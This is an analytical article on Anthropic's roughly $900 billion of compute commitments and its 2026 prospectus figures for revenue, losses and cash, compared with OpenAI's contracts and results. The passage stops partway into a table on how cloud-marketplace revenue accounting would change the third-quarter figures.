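While investors competed for its shares, Anthropic was signing computing contracts worth several times what they invested. CNBC's article on Daniela Amodei's January 2026 interview put the company's compute commitments at roughly $100 billion. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz put them at about $800 billion. An amendment filed on 10 November gave a total of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

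The January figure of roughly $100 billion was the sum of three announced deals. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In November it announced a $50 billion data-centre plan with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* also lists an agreement that month to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. Outsiders had not seen the terms and could not tell how much of the total Anthropic had to pay.

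By mid-2026 the investor site inter.capital still counted only about $145 billion of disclosed commitments, partly because Google and Broadcom had published no dollar figure for theirs. It listed SpaceX at up to $45 billion, but by October the SpaceX commitment had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), based on a tracker of computing contracts, counted $245 billion in contracts that Anthropic had signed or amended since June. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributed the rush to Anthropic's surprise at the demand for two of its products, Claude Code and Cowork. The total therefore rose both because Anthropic bought much more computing capacity and because the IPO forced it to put numbers on deals it had already made.

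### The main contracts

The table lists the largest deals, with amounts from the prospectus and its first amendment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the three big cloud companies. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers SpaceX and the extra TPUs. The Broadcom figure is from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

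| Supplier | Amount | Period | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, for up to 5 gigawatts | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
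| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, extra TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Committed, but the amount depends on price and delivery |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of leases | – | Anthropic pays rent, some of it in notes |

Anthropic also has contracts with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. These account for most or all of a further $85 billion, a figure calculated by subtraction from the totals that Kahn reported. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, which runs a network for delivering web content. The table omits Nvidia because Anthropic mostly rents Nvidia's chips from others, including SpaceX.

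### How the contracts work

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. For example, if it used only $90 billion of Amazon's capacity by April 2036, it would owe Amazon up to $20 billion for capacity it had not used. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, so it could not cancel them just because demand for Claude fell.

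These minimums also limit the benefit of using several suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spent years on software that decides which jobs run on which company's chips. Anthropic can use this software to move work to the cheapest chips, but if its spending with another supplier then falls below the minimum, it must still pay that supplier the full minimum.

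The SpaceX agreements are far easier to leave. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity by December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $34 billion a year that Sean calculates for the three big clouds together if their minimums are spread evenly. But either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that the capacity could be gone by the end of May, before the longer-term capacity meant to replace it arrives. The "up to $120.5 billion" figure is therefore a poor guide to both what Anthropic must pay and what it can count on receiving. SpaceX has a strong reason to stay, though, because Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimates in *Adding it Up* that the deal's yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

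Anthropic is also moving closer to running its own sites, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases what it needs. Anthropic expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. 22V Research estimated that recent deals with Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with $2 billion for a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips.

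The comparison exaggerates the saving, because chips are most of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI reported that investors had lent $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. Spread over five years, that is about $7 billion per gigawatt a year, and adding the shell brings the cost to about $9 billion. That figure excludes interest, electricity and repairs, and the chips being compared are different, so the real saving is smaller than the $7 billion difference that remains, though it could still be large. In exchange, Anthropic gives up some flexibility, since it would have to find another use for the buildings and chips if demand fell.

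In the TPU deal, a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, this arrangement was reportedly designed to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the loans in case of default, and the lenders bear the risk on the other $4.5 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. New notes carry 13% interest during what the contract calls a breach period.

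Paying for computing with notes makes cash burn a misleading measure of efficiency. Anthropic can pay a quarter's rent on a chip with a note and report no cash spent on it. Its burn ratio looks better that year, but it has to repay the note later with interest.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Google and Amazon sell computing power to Anthropic, own shares in the company and have promised to invest more. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and offered to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in April and offered to invest another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

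Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. Amazon's offer fits that description well, since Amazon invests more if Anthropic takes more capacity. But the suppliers' investments cover only part of what Anthropic must spend with them. Amazon's new investment is at most $20 billion, or 18% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with it. Google's is at most $30 billion, or 25% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

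Google can also defer money tied to the revenue targets, so if sales fell short, Anthropic could lose access to funding just as its fixed payments became harder to meet. Anthropic has so far exceeded the targets, according to Zinner, and had not drawn any of the $20 billion by the end of June.

A supplier with a large stake in Anthropic may be more patient than an ordinary creditor. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than twice what it can expect from the compute contract in an average year. Amazon would probably rather renegotiate than push Anthropic into default, but it has little obligation to do so, and Anthropic's suppliers also need chips for their own AI products. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora,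 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that relying on so few suppliers creates "dependencies and potential vulnerabilities".

Amazon and Google have limited formal power over Anthropic. Their agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each can waive its own cap. Anthropic also issued a class of non-voting shares that it described as held mainly by strategic business partners. The prospectus sections on main shareholders and related parties are based on voting shares, so they omit Amazon and Google, the company's most important business partners.

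### Why the totals differ

Fortune published two different totals on the day the prospectus appeared. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn reported at least $475 billion in cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Anthropic had left its own total blank, so each journalist had to decide which commitments to include.

Forlini combined $417 billion of purchase commitments with the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for extra TPUs. The article dates the $417 billion to a deal on 31 December 2025, which cannot be right, because Anthropic signed its biggest contracts in 2026. Kahn's upper figure is the sum of the $475 billion, $150 billion for the extra TPUs, and $125.2 billion of lease payments that Forlini mentioned but did not include. Replacing the $125.2 billion with Rijo's $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases gives $786 billion, which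 may be how Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $475 billion (Kahn) | Cloud purchases |
| $542–567 billion (Forlini) | Purchase commitments and the TPU estimate |
| $671.5 billion (AIStockWire) | Signed computing contracts at face value, with "up to" amounts counted in full |
| $895.4 billion (Anthropic, 2 November) | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September |
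| $900.9 billion (Anthropic, 10 November) | The same, updated |

Half of the last figure, $451.2 billion, is payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun. Some of these leases depend on the landlord getting permits or a loan. AIStockWire leaves data-centre leases out of its total because a company that leases a building often resells the capacity as a cloud service, so adding both the lease and the cloud contract could count the same money twice.

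The increase from $800 billion in October to $900.9 billion in November therefore probably came more from disclosure than from new spending. Google's minimum, for instance, rose by only $6.8 billion between the prospectus and the first amendment. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of contractual obligations, so the final bill could be even higher.

The totals also aren't equally firm. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable amount is the starting point for estimating what Anthropic would have to pay in a crisis, while the whole $900.9 billion indicates how much capacity it hopes to have.

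### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

OpenAI's figure of $1.4 trillion over eight years included both firm contracts and looser plans, such as the Nvidia agreement. By February 2026, its reported target was about $600 billion through 2030.

By November, AIStockWire had counted $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, $250 billion is with Microsoft, and $138 billion is with Amazon, based on subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from Amazon's total for the two labs. The remaining $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave and Cerebras, and OpenAI can partly cancel those contracts. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether it can cancel the other $688 billion. Anthropic looks more tightly bound to its contracts than OpenAI partly because it has had to publish its terms.

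By AIStockWire's count, Anthropic's signed contracts were worth 92% as much as OpenAI's. Headline figures in January had put them at about 7%, but that comparison was misleading because it set OpenAI's most ambitious plans against a few early Anthropic deals. Anthropic now buys computing on a similar scale to OpenAI. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, three quarters of OpenAI's $600 billion target for roughly the same years.

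### The commitment multiples

In January, Anthropic had $100 billion of computing commitments and a revenue run rate of $8 billion to $10 billion, a commitment multiple of 10 to 12. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualised. With $800 billion of commitments in October, the multiple was almost unchanged at 11.8. With the official total of $900.9 billion, it is 13.3.

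| | Commitments | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | about $100 billion | $8–10 billion | 10 to 12 |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | $1.4 trillion | just over $20 billion | almost 70 |
| Anthropic, November 2026, all commitments | $900.9 billion | $67.8 billion | 13 |
| Anthropic, November 2026, signed contracts | $671.5 billion | $67.8 billion | 10 |
| OpenAI, November 2026, signed contracts | $730.4 billion | $25–33 billion (June) | 22 to 29 |

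OpenAI had not filed publicly, and its revenue in the last row comes from PitchBook's June estimates. That revenue had probably grown since, so its multiple is too high. But OpenAI would have needed annualised revenue of about $74 billion to match Anthropic's multiple of 10, more than double the top of PitchBook's range. By this measure Anthropic was very likely still the more cautious of the two, though the gap had narrowed a lot since January. Much of that change came from counting OpenAI's signed contracts instead of its plans.

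Anthropic's multiple looks less steady when it is based on recorded revenue. Revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, which gives a January multiple of 22. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, and the later total of $900.9 billion is about 26 times that. The increase is modest and could come entirely from the wider set of obligations in the later total.

### In step with sales, or newly exposed?

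On a favourable reading, Anthropic was about as stretched financially in November as in January, since its revenue had risen about sevenfold and its commitments eight- or ninefold. Its spending on compute and infrastructure also fell as a share of revenue, from about 200% in the first half of 2025 to 58% in the third quarter of 2026.

The bet was also far smaller than the one Dario Amodei had warned about, in which a lab needs revenue to grow a hundredfold in two years. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. That leaves $380.9 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by 73% from the third-quarter rate to cover that, and would have to triple, to about $200 billion a year, to keep compute at 58% of revenue. Revenue had just grown by 47% in one quarter. PitchBook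 (2026) estimated that the valuation in the May funding round already assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

Buying too little capacity also cost Anthropic money. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which it said was significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Some of the multi-year contracts will replace this short-term capacity, so signing them may save money even though it raises the commitment multiple.

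The less favourable reading is that the kind of risk changed even though the ratio stayed constant. In January, Anthropic's obligations were largely plans and upper limits. By November, it owed three companies at least $276.2 billion however much computing it used, while most of its own customers could cut back at short notice. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash it needs for these commitments, and that it expected its growth rate to decline.

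Larger commitments make a mistake harder to repair. When Anthropic was committed to $100 billion, a single funding round like the one in May could have paid for more than half of it. Even OpenAI's record $122 billion round would cover less than a seventh of $900.9 billion.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic limits this risk by planning its purchases around a forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects growth to be faster in about nine cases out of ten. That is a careful policy if the forecasts are good, but outsiders have not seen them, and the company's forecasts for early 2026 were far too low, though that is the safer direction in which to be wrong. The payment schedule favors the first reading for the next year or two, but after that Anthropic depends on growth that its customers have not committed to.

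### If revenue stalls

Suppose that Anthropic's revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year and it signs no new contracts. The commitment multiple would then fall. By September 2027 Anthropic would have paid $70.7 billion, and the remaining $830.2 billion would be 12.2 times revenue. At the end of 2030 the multiple would be 6.6. The company would look safer every year, while its finances got worse:

| With revenue stuck at $67.8 billion a year | Commitments due | Revenue | Shortfall |
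|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $67.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $220.4 billion | $160.5 billion |
| Total | $451.6 billion | $288.2 billion | $163.4 billion |

At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Even without money from the IPO, this would cover its computing contracts until about the autumn of 2030, but salaries and other costs would use it up considerably sooner. The financial pressure is greatest before 2031. The remaining $449.3 billion is spread over 15 years, or about $30 billion a year, which the company could pay from its current revenue.

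Anthropic could cut some of the bill by leaving its deal with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors also count $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can be terminated, nearly all of them due after September 2027. The shortfall would disappear if all of these fell due by 2030 and Anthropic could escape every one, but that is too optimistic. Many of the conditions concern a supplier's financing or permits and don't let Anthropic leave just because it has too few customers. Dropping capacity would also leave it with less compute for research.

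If revenue halved, the multiple would immediately double to about 27, close to OpenAI's in the table. The multiple would also rise if Anthropic kept signing contracts while revenue stalled. In that case, another $245 billion over the next year, the amount it signed or amended in the few months after June, would raise the multiple to about 16. A rising multiple is therefore a useful warning that a lab's commitments are growing faster than its revenue, but a falling one is reassuring only if revenue is also growing.

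## What the October 2026 prospectus showed about revenue, losses and cash

When Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, outsiders could compare its claims of efficiency with a full set of accounts. For the first half of 2026, it reported $16.3 billion of revenue, an operating loss of $693 million, a net loss of $80.7 billion and $3.9 billion of cash from operations. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added the third quarter. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, as Rijo points out, and include the only quarter in which Anthropic reported an operating profit.

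### Revenue and the first operating profit

Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first three months of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
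| Revenue | $4.731 billion | $11.555 billion | $16.956 billion |
| Growth on the quarter before | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure, share of revenue | about 73% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | –$1,667 million | +$974 million | –$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

The first-quarter growth rate, computing share and operating loss are calculated from Anthropic's yearly and half-yearly totals. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

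Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%. The first version of the S-1 contained accounts only to the end of June, but it put third-quarter revenue at 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) used that ratio to estimate revenue of about $16.9 billion. Some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the company had only 26 days after the quarter ended to produce accounts fit for a prospectus, and expected the results in the next amendment. That amendment came a week later and gave revenue of $16.956 billion and a margin of 15%.

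The quarterly figures also support the run-rate revenue that Anthropic had been announcing all year. It claimed $9 billion at the end of 2025, when fourth-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $8.2 billion. In late May it claimed $47 billion, and second-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $46.2 billion. Both claims are somewhat higher than the quarterly figures, as they should be for a growing company that measures its run rate near the end of a quarter.

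Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit was $415 million higher than the $559 million it had forecast to investors in May, and its revenue was about $650 million higher than the forecast $10.9 billion. More than 60% of the extra revenue therefore became operating profit. A lab that has already paid for its computing capacity can earn a lot from extra customers, at least until that capacity is full.

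Much of the growth came from customers who were already paying. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year before, so if both figures cover comparable periods, these customers brought in roughly three quarters of it. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months.

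Some of this revenue looks less secure. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' sales of $33.2 billion, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the combined operating loss for the period. Anthropic would lose such revenue as it got better at enforcing those policies.

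### How an $80.7 billion loss cost almost no cash

Most of the net loss came from a rise in the value of convertible notes that Anthropic had sold to investors. These notes are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares, so their value rises with the value of the shares. Anthropic reports the notes as debt at their current value, and each increase counts as an expense even though Anthropic pays out no cash.

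Suppose a small lab raises $100 million by selling a note that its holder can exchange for 10 million shares. The shares are worth $10 each, so the note and the shares have the same value. A year later the shares are worth $40. The holder could now exchange the note for shares worth $400 million, so the lab raises the debt in its accounts from $100 million to $400 million and records the $300 million increase as an expense. If the business itself made $50 million that year, its results look like this:

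| | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million |
| Operating costs | –$450 million |
| Operating profit | $50 million |
| Increase in the value of the note | –$300 million |
| Net loss | –$250 million |
| Cash paid to the holder of the note | $0 |

When the holder exchanges the note, the lab issues 10 million shares and removes the $400 million debt from its books. If the share price had fallen to $30 before then, the lab would have recorded a $100 million gain, also unrelated to its business.

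The expense measures a real cost, but the other shareholders bear it. If the lab had waited until its shares were worth $40, it could have raised $100 million by selling 2.5 million of them. Instead it issued 10 million, and the extra 7.5 million are worth $300 million. A lab that grows quickly after selling notes on these terms reports a larger loss than one that does badly.

Anthropic's first half follows the same pattern on a larger scale:

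| First half of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | –$0.7 billion |
| Change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | –$72.4 billion |
| Other items outside operations | –$7.7 billion |
| Net loss | –$80.7 billion |

The $7.7 billion is what remains after subtracting the first two lines from the total. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) mistakenly attributes everything beyond the $72.4 billion to computing, staff and research. The operating loss already includes those costs, so the remainder must come from items such as interest, tax or other financing costs.

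Some of these charges were profit for Amazon, which held Anthropic convertible notes. Its stake included $42.2 billion of the notes in the spring, after the February round had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money. If Amazon's notes rose in proportion, they gained almost $58 billion, so they could explain much of the charge. In one quarter of the first half, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising.

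Mowshowitz dismisses the loss, arguing that holders have in effect already converted their notes. That describes the economics fairly, since no holder would ask for the original loan back when the shares are worth several times more. But the charges continued in the accounts, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes. The net loss for 2025 was $42.0 billion, also several times the company's revenue that year.

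Operating results and cash flow are better measures than net loss of how well Anthropic uses capital. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was also almost three times its operating loss, so a comparison of the two labs by net loss mostly reflects how they raised money and how fast their valuations rose.

### Capital raised and cash held

Mowshowitz summarises the filing as $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, and concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money". Both figures are accurate. As of 30 June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $131.651 billion, with $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The difference between the amounts raised and held is $9.4 billion. Blake compares the amount raised with the cash alone, which makes the difference look like $28.7 billion.

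Customers paid for most of Anthropic's spending, and the $9.4 billion is the part that investors covered. Operating costs in the first half of 2026 alone were about $17 billion. From 2023 to June 2026 the company recorded $21.3 billion of revenue, so it must have spent around $31 billion in total, if we treat revenue as cash received and ignore interest and borrowing.

On this measure, Anthropic had used about 44 cents of capital for each dollar of its total revenue to date, a low figure for a lab that trains its own frontier models. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 alone, nearly as much as Anthropic had used since its founding.

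The share of capital still unspent is a worse measure than the $9.4 billion consumed, because it depends heavily on how recently Anthropic raised money. Anthropic raised $95 billion, two thirds of its total, in its February and May rounds. The May round closed about a month before the June accounts, which was too little time to spend the $65 billion it raised. Without those two rounds, Anthropic would have held 80% of the capital it had raised, rather than 93%, but would still have consumed $9.4 billion.

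Growth also reduced the amount of capital consumed. Operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 and produced $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, the first positive result. So at the end of 2025, the gap between capital raised and cash held may have been as much as $13 billion on cumulative revenue of $5 billion, or about $2.60 of capital per dollar of revenue. Six months of very fast sales growth brought that ratio down to 44 cents.

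In the summer of 2025, Anthropic expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026. Instead, its operations generated 24 cents for every dollar of revenue in the first half, before any spending on buildings and equipment. Pay in shares explains part of the difference between the operating loss and the positive cash flow. It rose to $2.2 billion from $286 million a year earlier. Adding it back turns the $693 million loss into a surplus of $1.5 billion. The remaining $2.4 billion of operating cash flow must come from other sources, which could include advance payments from customers, bills that Anthropic has not yet paid, and interest on its large cash balance. Of these, only the interest would bring in money year after year.

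Anthropic lost money in the half-year when staff pay in shares is included. On an adjusted basis, which excludes that pay, it made a profit of $1.6 billion. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, citing its cash flow, but paying staff in shares is a cost to the other owners even when it uses no cash.

Judging capital efficiency by cash used also favours a company that rents nearly everything. Anthropic's suppliers raised the capital for the data centres, and Anthropic will pay for it through the roughly $900 billion of purchases and leases it has signed. Anthropic has used little of its own investors' money so far, but that is weak evidence of how much capital its business needs in total.

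An owner might also object to holding so much cash, and ask why a company that had consumed $9.4 billion needed to sell shares for $141 billion. Idle money also lowers PitchBook's ratio of run-rate revenue to capital raised, which was 37 cents per dollar for Anthropic in June. Dividing annualised third-quarter revenue by the filing's June total for capital raised gives 48 cents. Anthropic's best answer is that $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year to September 2027, and suppliers are more likely to build for a customer that can show it has the money.

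Cash and short-term investments barely changed in the third quarter and stood at $131.9 billion at the end of September. Anthropic may have taken in some new investment during the quarter, which would hide a cash outflow. The company planned to sell 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer in the IPO, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the estimated $70 to $78 a share, it would receive between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees, several times all the cash it had consumed up to June.

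### Slower growth and more expensive compute

Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the dollar increase had not shrunk in any earlier quarter in the filing.

Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz blames a run of weak Anthropic models while OpenAI's were strong. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the models, the slowdown could reverse quickly, but a lab with fixed computing bills would then depend on staying ahead with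 every release.

Operating expenses grew faster than sales, rising 66% from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure account for about $4.3 billion of the increase, and a charge for matching employees' donations to charity accounts for up to $2.0 billion, so other costs added little.

Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to the donation charge and the $5.0 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute. The donation charge used no cash and was unrelated to running AI models. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter and a similar share of revenue. The adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%. That pay was a little over $1 billion in each quarter, so excluding it raised the margin less when revenue was larger.

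The short-term compute matters more for judging efficiency. If long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity for 12% less, Anthropic would have broken even, even with the donation charge. Its caution about ordering capacity therefore cost it money, and may have made the difference between a profit and a loss this quarter.

In press coverage of the filing, the closest thing to an efficiency claim is Anthropic's statement that second-quarter revenue "grew 1,368% year-over-year" while compute and infrastructure expenses "grew 300%". Revenue per dollar of that spending rose from about 57 cents in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.08 a year later. This claim is much easier to test than "do more with less", and the accounts support it.

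That ratio is also from Anthropic's best quarter. In the third quarter, each dollar spent on compute brought in $1.72, about 17% less. The ratio covers all computing, including research, so it can improve because customers pay more, because chips do more work, or because sales grow while the research budget does not. Blake puts compute and infrastructure spending for the half at $9 billion, more than the $7.3 billion spent in all of 2025. Other press accounts gave $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for running models for customers. Those add up to $12.1 billion, more than Blake's total, so the research figure probably includes salaries. If it does, research took about three quarters of the computing budget, somewhat less than the four fifths those accounts implied.

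Anthropic told investors that "our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue", and did not promise that the ratio would keep improving. Blake reports that the company does not expect to be profitable for several years. Companies have a legal reason to sound gloomy when listing risks, because shareholders can sue over dangers that a prospectus left out. Still, this outlook is more cautious than the forecast of breaking even in 2028 that had made Anthropic look attractive a year earlier.

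### OpenAI's results for the same months

OpenAI had not published a prospectus, so its 2026 figures come from press reports about investor documents and calls. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that sales had risen by nearly 50% in three months after a period of slower growth. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that sales were almost three times their level a year earlier, and also gives the losses that The Wall Street Journal saw in investor documents.

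| | Anthropic, Q2 | OpenAI, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.2 billion | –$10.1 billion | +$2.5 billion | –$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | –150% | 15% | –109% |
| Adjusted costs per dollar of revenue | $0.81 | $2.50 | $0.85 | $2.09 |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter. In the third quarter, its adjusted costs were about $14.4 billion, compared with OpenAI's $20.9 billion, so it was spending roughly two thirds as much as OpenAI while selling 1.7 times as much. When Daniela Amodei said in January that the company worked with "a fraction" of its rivals' resources, the case for its efficiency relied on forecasts, but by November there were results to support it. Most of the gap between the two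 companies came from Anthropic's higher sales rather than from a small budget.

Both labs leave share-based pay out of their adjusted figures, and including it would widen the gap between them in dollars. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report. Including it would bring OpenAI's operating loss to about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss, including share-based pay and the donation charge, was about 3 cents per dollar. OpenAI's loss differs from its cash burn, as the Chinese article also notes, so these figures cannot show how long its money will last.

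EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculates that OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, although the loss itself grew by $800 million. Between the two quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of sales came with more than a dollar of additional costs. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its adjusted costs by about $5 billion, so it earned only a little on its additional sales.

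Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's recovery to new models, large price cuts and a push into AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business with companies had doubled in the quarter and now supplied more than half of revenue. OpenAI was thus relying more on corporate customers, who had made Anthropic's finances look better. It had also been showing advertisements in ChatGPT since February, though in August these were bringing in only about $1 billion a year.

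OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue at the end of September was about $50 billion. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion, so sales must have risen sharply towards the end of the quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had told investors $70 billion a month before. According to Axios, OpenAI said in early September that it was on track to exceed $40 billion, so the $70 billion may have been a target for later in the year.

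The new revenue figures also show that OpenAI's computing contracts were still larger relative to revenue than Anthropic's, but by a smaller margin than older estimates suggested. OpenAI's signed contracts of $730.4 billion are about 18 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, whereas June estimates put the multiple at 22 to 29. Anthropic's multiple is about 10 on the same basis, which excludes data-centre leases, and about 13 when all its signed purchases and leases are included.

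### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

All these comparisons use revenue, which the two labs count differently. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' share of each sale as revenue and then as an expense, while OpenAI leaves the partner's share out of its revenue on certain sales. The treatment depends on whether the lab is the "principal" in the sale or an "agent". A principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, so it records the whole price, while an agent only arranges the sale and records its commission. Anthropic considers itself the principal. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

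The question matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud companies' marketplaces. In April, OpenAI's Denise Dresser gave staff an estimate implying that switching methods would cut Anthropic's revenue by about 27%. The source who spoke to Axios put the effect at 6% to 10%.

The marketplace figure helps to choose between the two estimates. If half of the revenue comes through partners, a 6% to 10% reduction in the total means that partners keep 12% to 20% of what those customers pay. Dresser's figure would require them to keep more than half. That seems high for reselling another company's product, though partners that also supply the computing might negotiate unusual terms. The lower range is more plausible, although both people had an interest in the answer. The table shows how each estimate would change the third-quarter figures.

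| Third quarter of 2026 | As reported | Revenue 6% lower | Revenue 10% lower | Revenue 27% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
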